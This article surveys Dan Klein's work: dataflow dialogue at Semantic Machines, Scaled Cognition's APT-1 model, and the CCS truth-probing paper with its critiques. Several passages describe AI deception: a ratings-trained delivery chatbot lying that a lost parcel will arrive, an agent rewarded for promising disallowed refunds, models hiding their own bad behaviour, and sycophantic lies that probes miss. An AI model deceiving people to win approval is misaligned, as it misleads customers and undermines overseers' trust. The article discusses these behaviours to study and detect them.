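The user then asks what day of the week that is, and the network outputs `dayOfWeek(refer())`. The `refer` operator searches the graph for a recent match for "that" and finds the start time. A new node then computes the day of the week, which is Monday.

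Next the user asks, "What about in 2021?" The question mentions neither the retreat nor the day of the week, so a program written from scratch would have to recover both. The network writes this instead:

`revise(new=DateTimeSpec(year=2021), oldLoc=Constraint[DateTimeSpec](), rootLoc=RoleConstraint(output))`

Here `new` is the piece to insert, `oldLoc` describes the piece to replace (a date description), and `rootLoc` describes the computation to redo (one that answered an earlier request). The software finds "after now" in the earlier computation, replaces it with "in 2021" in a copy, and runs the copy. The answer is the day of the week the 2021 retreat starts.

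| Question | Chain of computations in the graph |
|---|---|
| When is the retreat? | now → after → event description → find event → start time |
| Which day of the week? | the same chain, extended with → day of week |
| And in 2021? | year 2021 → event description → find event → start time → day of week |

The old chain stays in the graph, so the user can still go back to the first retreat. The network predicts only a description of the node that `refer` should return, such as "an event on a Thursday". A hand-written rule then picks a matching node, giving priority to those closest to the previous request. If nothing recent matches, the rule can search the calendar.

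The same mechanism handles errors. If someone asks about February 30, the date node fails and everything that depends on it waits. The assistant explains the problem, the user says "I meant March", and `revise` replaces the month. The system also treats a missing detail as an error. When a user asks for a meeting without naming it, the assistant asks for the name and adds the answer to the waiting program, so nobody has to script the order of the questions.

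To train and test the system, the team built SMCalFlow, a set of 41,517 English conversations about calendars, weather, places and people, with 155,923 user turns. Crowd workers wrote the requests freely, and annotators playing the assistant wrote the correct program for each one. SMCalFlow was the largest annotated dataset of its kind that the team knew of. MultiWOZ, a popular earlier one, had 10,419 conversations, and its programs used 35 function and argument names, compared with 338 for SMCalFlow. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022), a paper by outside researchers, noted that such rich programs are harder to predict and presumably took thousands of hours to annotate.

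The main experiment tested whether `refer` and `revise` help. Bufe and colleagues trained one network on programs that used the operators and another on programs that repeated the earlier computations in full. The second network could still copy from previous turns. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the annotator's program after references and simple revisions were expanded.

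| Turns in the test set | With the operators | Spelled out in full |
|---|---|---|
| All 21,224 | 66.5% | 60.6% |
| 8,965 that refer to earlier turns | 57.4% | 46.5% |
| 3,315 that revise earlier turns | 56.5% | 47.4% |

The operators made little difference on MultiWOZ, where references are simpler. This is consistent with the operators being responsible for the larger gains elsewhere. The program-based approach still tracked 22.0% of whole MultiWOZ conversations without a mistake, compared with 16.8% for TRADE, a leading specialised system.

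Exact matching overstates the network's error rate. Of 100 errors the team examined by hand, 15 were acceptable programs and three were annotators' mistakes. Even allowing for that, the network got more than a quarter of requests wrong. Running a program against a real calendar keeps the assistant from making up the date of the retreat, but the assistant can still look up the wrong event.

### Scaled Cognition

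Klein's next company, Scaled Cognition, grew out of his time at Microsoft. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, which interviewed him in April 2026, someone there would build an astonishing AI prototype every few weeks, and three months later it would be abandoned because nobody could make it reliable enough to ship. He and Roth founded Scaled Cognition to build models that businesses could trust to take actions. The company is unrelated to Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin.

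Sources differ on when Scaled Cognition began. SiliconANGLE's *Scaled Cognition nabs $100M to automate high stakes customer interactions* (2026) gives 2022, while Humantic AI lists Klein as starting there in February 2023. In a post reproduced in *Research Notes*, the company said that Khosla Ventures led its $21 million seed round and that it had developed APT-1, its first model, for less than $11 million in total. Klein has since said that its newer models are larger.

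On June 25, 2026 the company announced a further $100 million in funding, again led by Khosla Ventures. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Scaled Cognition Proposes a More ‘Reliable’ Approach to AI* (Rosenbush, 2026) reported a valuation of $750 million. Genesys, which sells customer service software to more than 8,000 organisations in total, also invested. It uses APT for the virtual agents in its Genesys Cloud platform. Scaled Cognition (2026) said in its press release that Fortune 500 companies in finance, healthcare, telecoms and insurance were already using its models, and that it expected its customers to automate more than a billion service interactions over the following year.

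### How APT-1 works

APT stands for Agentic Pretrained Transformer. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as calls to other software, in pursuit of a goal. Klein says a chatbot that only looks up documents and answers questions is not an agent by that definition, though people often call it one. A customer service agent has to serve the company's goals and follow its policies as well as help the customer, so a bank's agent can't do whatever a caller asks.

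The company's main promise is to eliminate hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a language model that are false or have no basis in its sources. Klein admits that the boundary is unclear. If a system finds the right answer and rewords it, it is hard to say how much the wording can differ from the original before it counts as a hallucination. The promise is therefore easier to check for an account balance, which either matches the bank's record or doesn't, than for a paraphrase of a policy.

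An ordinary language model produces a stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Klein objects that nobody can say in advance what that stream will or won't contain, whereas software can allow or forbid an action. Roth told Rosenbush that APT predicts structured objects, such as programs and system queries, in addition to text. Semantic Machines did something similar. Klein adds that the model tracks where information came from and where it is allowed to go, which lets it tell whether a number came from a database or merely sounds plausible.

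According to Scaled Cognition's product page, *Conversational AI You Can Actually Trust*, businesses state their rules in ordinary language and enforce them with features called Copy Types and Function Conditions. The names suggest that Copy Types force a value to be copied unchanged from a record and Function Conditions block an action until certain conditions hold.

Suppose a customer asks an airline to refund a $240 ticket. An ordinary chatbot might describe a refund policy that sounds right because many airlines have it, or one that applies only to customers with a different frequent-flyer status. It might also say that the money is on its way when no refund has taken place. Judging by the public descriptions, APT-1 would go through roughly these steps:

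1. It sends a query to the booking system, which returns the fare type, the price and the customer's status.
2. The software compares these with the airline's refund conditions. If the ticket doesn't qualify, the refund action is unavailable, however persuasive the customer is.
3. If the ticket does qualify, the model requests the refund, copying the $240 from the booking record.
4. It checks that the refund went through before telling the customer so.

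Klein also wants the model to log its steps as it works, so that an auditor can see which record and which policy led to an action. If a chatbot is instead asked to explain an answer afterwards, its explanation may have little to do with how it reached that answer.

The steps don't prevent every mistake. The model can still misidentify the booking the customer means, and an employee may have entered the refund policy incorrectly. It is also unclear how much of a conversation the guarantees cover. Vinod Khosla, the lead investor, described APT to Rosenbush as a separate model that handles the parts of a system that need real reliability, while other parts of a query go elsewhere.

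### Training on simulated conversations

Web pages contain plenty of conversation but rarely record the database queries and other actions that should accompany it, so Scaled Cognition had to make its own training data. Baseten, which hosts AI models, says on its product page *APT-1 (Agentic Pretrained Transformer)* that the data are entirely synthetic and pair conversations with the actions that should follow. The model is trained further on interactions between simulated agents.

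This second stage is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training moves it towards those that earn more reward. The method works well for Go because the rules define every legal move and each game has a winner to learn from, even when two programs play at random. A conversation about a refund has no winner, and a model that trains on its own poor conversations may learn nothing useful.

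Klein's answer was to simulate the whole situation, including the customer, the agent, the software it can call, the policies and each side's goals. He did not tell Chain of Thought how the company scores the results. The scoring matters because an agent rewarded for pleasing simulated customers could learn to promise refunds that the airline doesn't allow.

Training directly on the task also helps explain the low cost. Klein says the usual approach is like learning French by reading English books and noting down the occasional French phrase. With enough books it would work up to a point, but it would be very wasteful.

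### The evidence for its reliability

Scaled Cognition has advertised APT-1 as "#1 on agentic benchmarks" in its funding post and on its product page. It did not say in either place which benchmarks it meant, what APT-1 scored or which models it beat, so readers cannot check the claim or tell whether it still holds. No outside test of the model appears to be public. Klein thinks the usual scores for such benchmarks measure the wrong thing.

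Scaled Cognition's customers are better evidence, since large companies in regulated industries have reasons to be careful. But the company has not published error rates from customers' use of APT, and Genesys, the most prominent customer, is also an investor. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist with no stake in the company, told Rosenbush that businesses need "programmatic reliability" because people can't check AI output at scale. His comment supports the company's aim but doesn't show whether APT achieves it.

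Khosla calls APT "a model that will not give you a wrong answer". The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate* treated this as a bold claim for a technology that works by probability, and noted that many earlier tools had promised reliability but delivered only improvement. The company's own products also suggest some caution. It sells a simulator that imitates a customer's systems so that developers can test an agent before launch, and live monitoring that flags and blocks policy violations. Both are sensible precautions, but the monitoring would be much less necessary if the model could never break a policy.

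Roth has described the approach more cautiously than the company's marketing does. He told Rosenbush that it relies on the limited range of requests in business settings, and that for a model meant to handle everything "these techniques don't really work". The refund example fits this description because the airline can list the relevant actions and rules in advance. Scaled Cognition hopes to expand from customer service into IT support, human resources and finance, and someone will have to define the actions and rules for each of these too.

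## Whether language models tell the truth: Klein's research and public views

Around the time he started Scaled Cognition, Klein was also working on a different approach to false output. It looks inside a language model for a signal that separates true statements from false ones, instead of restricting what the model can do. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022), which Klein co-wrote with the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt and the two lead authors, presents the method, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).

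Burns and colleagues argued that training on human writing teaches a model people's misconceptions, and that training on human ratings can teach it to make errors the raters don't notice. They doubted that larger models would fix either problem, because the fault lies in the training goal. Labelled answers can't fix it either when nobody can check them. CCS therefore finds its signal without labels, much as Klein's thesis found grammar without annotated trees.

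### Contrast-Consistent Search

The method relies on a simple property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true, and they can't both be false. For the question "Are cats mammals?" it works like this:

1. Write the question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both texts through the language model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an output.
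3. Normalise the activations. The two texts differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes most of this difference by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No".
4. Fit a probe, a small classifier that turns the activations φ into a probability that the text is true: p = σ(θ·φ + b). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself doesn't change.

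Fitting the probe means choosing θ and b to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the loss for one question is:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by giving one half to everything, so the second term pushes the lower probability towards zero. Some invented values show how the terms work together:

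| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The final answer is based on the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". But the loss doesn't determine whether high or low values mean "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe in whichever direction gave the higher accuracy, which is a small use of labels, and sketched a way to avoid it.

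They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They mainly compared it with asking the model directly, after correcting its tendency to favour one answer. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Asking the model | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
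| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Average without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

The average leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. T5 accounts for more than half of the four-point gain. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for asking the model.

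In the most interesting test, Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer wrongly by putting a series of incorrectly answered questions before the real one. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations apparently still held the right answer when the output was wrong. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, which weakens the result. The unfamiliar format, rather than the false examples, may have caused the errors.

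### What the probe finds

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), mostly from Google DeepMind, criticized the reasoning behind the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that many properties other than truth also satisfy the CCS loss. For any yes-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives a loss of zero, because the two probabilities add up to one and the lower is zero. The proof doesn't show that a simple probe can compute such a property, or that training would find it, so they also ran experiments.

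In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. CCS was supposed to detect whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance, and in many of the 50 runs the probe instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion. When the prompt described only her general attitude, almost half of the probes still learned her view of the texts that attitude affected.

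These prompts are artificial, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged of the first one, and in a model trained to follow instructions the effect was as clear only when Alice's opinion was repeated emphatically. The reviews' real sentiment was still visible in the activations, though less prominently. The experiments therefore show that CCS finds whatever difference is most prominent and that its constraints don't pick out truth. They don't show that models lack a truth signal. The 2022 results had already suggested this weakness in CCS, because a standard technique that takes the direction of greatest variation between the paired texts, with no consistency loss, scored 70.1%, almost as much as CCS.

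Burns and colleagues had suggested adding more constraints. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method by normalising activations within groups of similar examples, which should remove a distraction like "Banana". Alice is harder to deal with because her opinion about what is true looks a lot like a belief. Farquhar and colleagues expected that problem to affect later unsupervised methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) kept the idea of logical consistency but searched for a consistent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Its algorithm starts with a few random labels, adds more one at a time, and fixes contradictions as they arise.

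Probes trained with labels can also fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes on a model's early layers could be nearly perfect on simple statements but wrong on nearly all statements of the same kind that contained "not". Probes on the middle layers handled both. A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) described probes that failed even though the truth was still readable from the activations. They failed because their training examples couldn't separate the truth from the answer the model was instructed to give.

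### Plausibility engines

By 2026 Klein was describing language models in much less hopeful terms. In his April interview with Chain of Thought, he called them "plausibility engines" and traced this to their original use in speech recognition. A speech recogniser can tell "yes" from "no" by sound, but it needs a language model to estimate whether a person was more likely to have meant "no" or "know". Klein argued that modern models judge plausibility far more deeply, but that they still judge only plausibility. People call the output truth when it's right and hallucination when it's wrong, he said, but "the model does not internally distinguish between those". He recommends using a model that tracks where its information came from, and Scaled Cognition sells one.

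Taken literally, the remark conflicts with the paper he co-wrote in 2022, which argued that something inside a model roughly separates true from false. The two can be reconciled if this signal exists but doesn't control what the model writes. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed how that could happen in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, because this helped it predict what came next. Such a model uses the distinction to predict which text is likely, so after a run of false statements it predicts another false one.

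Much of what a model's internal states reveal about its errors seems to be available without them, though. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built an error detector from information available on the output side. Adding the model's internal states raised the detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

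So Klein's remark is too strong as a description of what models contain, but more defensible as a claim about ordinary text generation, where a truth signal is not guaranteed to determine the output. He was more careful in Beyond The Prompt's *Nobody Is Getting New Manager Training for Their AI Team* (2026), where he said that a database asked for the population of Berkeley returns either a figure or "not found", whereas a language model produces a number that looks like a city's population. He said models lack metacognition, or knowledge about their own knowledge. But he accepted that further training can teach a model to push back or decline, and he expected newer systems to start showing metacognitive behaviour.

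Klein also traced the guessing to what people reward. He told Chain of Thought that people prefer an answer they believe over "I don't know", and often can't tell when that answer is wrong. Training on their preferences therefore encourages guessing, but a developer who rewards something else may get a different result.

### Prompts, benchmarks and models that check models

Klein also objects to prompts as a way of controlling a model. He says a prompt is a hint, with no precise meaning and no guarantee that the model will follow it. When an instruction doesn't work, developers can only reword it, put it in capitals or add exclamation marks, which he sees as a sign that something is wrong with the approach. He is right that a prompt guarantees nothing, though a model can still follow one very reliably in practice. Developers can also put ordinary software around a model to block forbidden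 actions, but Klein argues in Beyond The Prompt that they usually end up restricting the model until it does almost nothing. His own approach doesn't entirely avoid the ambiguity of language, because Scaled Cognition's customers also write their rules in ordinary sentences.

Klein criticizes benchmarks for favoring agents that usually succeed at any task over agents that always succeed at some tasks. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of getting any task right, while another always succeeds on 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The first scores 90 and the second 70. But the first has only about a 0.003% chance of completing a given task a hundred times in a row, so a company couldn't safely use it for anything. The company could use the second for 70% of its tasks, if it knew which ones. This is a good argument for businesses that handle the same request thousands of times. It matters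 less for work that someone will check anyway, or that only has to succeed once, such as finding a proof. The idea isn't new. Since 2024, Tau-bench, the agent benchmark Klein used as his example, has had a score for succeeding in every one of several attempts.

The obvious remedy for an unreliable model is a second model to check it. Klein's reply is that "now you have two problems". If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of turns. But cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so he puts the real accuracy at something like 82%. Small differences per turn add up over a conversation of 20 turns:

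| Arrangement | Right on each turn | Conversations with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 80% | 1% |
| With a checker that makes similar errors | 82% | 2% |
| With a checker that makes independent errors | 96% | 44% |

Even with the independent checker, more than half of conversations contain a mistake. A system would need about 99.5% accuracy on each turn to get 90% of conversations entirely right.

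The arithmetic is correct, but the 82% is illustrative, not measured. The table also assumes that errors fall independently from one turn to the next, which doesn't fit well with Klein's point about hard cases. If some conversations are hard throughout, errors will cluster in those, and more of the others will have none. In the extreme case, where every error falls in the same 18% of conversations, 82% would be free of errors instead of 2%. The real share is somewhere between those two figures and depends on the customers.

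A second model can sometimes be a useful judge. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) had one model process another's text and searched the observer's internal states for the point where a hallucination began. This worked at least as well as applying the same method to the model that wrote the text, even when the observer was the smaller model. They didn't test whether the two models miss the same errors, which Klein's argument depends on. A checker with independent information, such as a bank record, avoids his objection altogether.

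### Scale and problems with checkable answers

Klein believes that the gains from simply making models bigger have levelled off. He told Chain of Thought that training on more and more of the web worked until the good material ran out. He said that new technologies always look exponential at first but turn out to follow an S-curve, and that the next big gains will come from different ideas.

Klein compares this with computer chips, which kept improving through a series of new ideas as well as by packing in more transistors. He doesn't think scaling has stopped working altogether, and Scaled Cognition's newer models are larger than its first. His broader account, in which one S-curve follows another, is hard to test because any acceleration can count as the start of a new curve.

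Klein sees an old idea in reasoning models. In his deliberately simplified description, they try many things and keep the one that works, much as parsers and translation systems used to search through alternatives. They should therefore do well where a correct answer is easy to recognise. His main example was mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not.

Klein thinks reasoning is often wasteful for familiar tasks. People who have done something a few times remember how to do it instead of working it out again. He adds that companies that charge by the token gain from the extra computation. One host of Beyond The Prompt found that slightly cynical, because as far as he knew the model companies were mostly losing money on such queries.

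### Public trust and AI risk

Klein's main concern about language models' effect on society is that their mistakes are harder to notice than those of earlier systems. Bad machine translations used to read badly, and search engines returned a list of pages that users had to judge for themselves. A chatbot gives a single fluent answer, often with no visible source. Klein says that when Scaled Cognition examines a company's existing system, the hallucination rate is often five times what the company had noticed, though he hasn't published data on this. People who can't tell true answers from false ones can only believe everything or believe nothing, and he thinks both are already happening.

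Reinforcement learning could make this worse. In Klein's example, a delivery company trains a chatbot to earn good ratings from customers. When a customer asks about a parcel that the database lists as lost, "it will arrive tomorrow" would earn a better rating than the truth, so training favours the lie, which is no longer an accident of guessing.

Probes like CCS might help catch lies, though Burns and colleagues hadn't tested theirs on models that actively lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth generally worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. This gap was wider in chat models than in the base models they are made from, so training a model to be an assistant seems to make such lies harder to catch. Probes trained on all the kinds together did catch them.

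Klein also thinks people misunderstand their role when they use a chatbot. Someone who has it write an email has gone from author to editor, and editing is often the harder job, but many people just press send. He wants the public to learn these skills and to demand systems that make answers easier to check. He told Beyond The Prompt that he habitually asks models about things he already knows. He finds that the answers are usually roughly right but nearly always contain a serious flaw, and he assumes the same is true in fields where he couldn't spot it. He also praised the technology in the same interview, calling its breadth and grasp of context "stunning".

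Klein appears to have taken no public position on catastrophic risk or AI regulation. He is not among the 228 people listed on an *Open Letter* urging California's governor to veto Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill, though his Berkeley colleague Ion Stoica heads the list. His absence is weak evidence of what he thought of the bill. The closest he has come to the subject is the 2022 paper, which warned that models might learn to lie about their own bad behaviour if human evaluators would penalise the truth. In 2026 he told Chain of Thought that while others talk about superintelligence, he is more interested in "super reliability".
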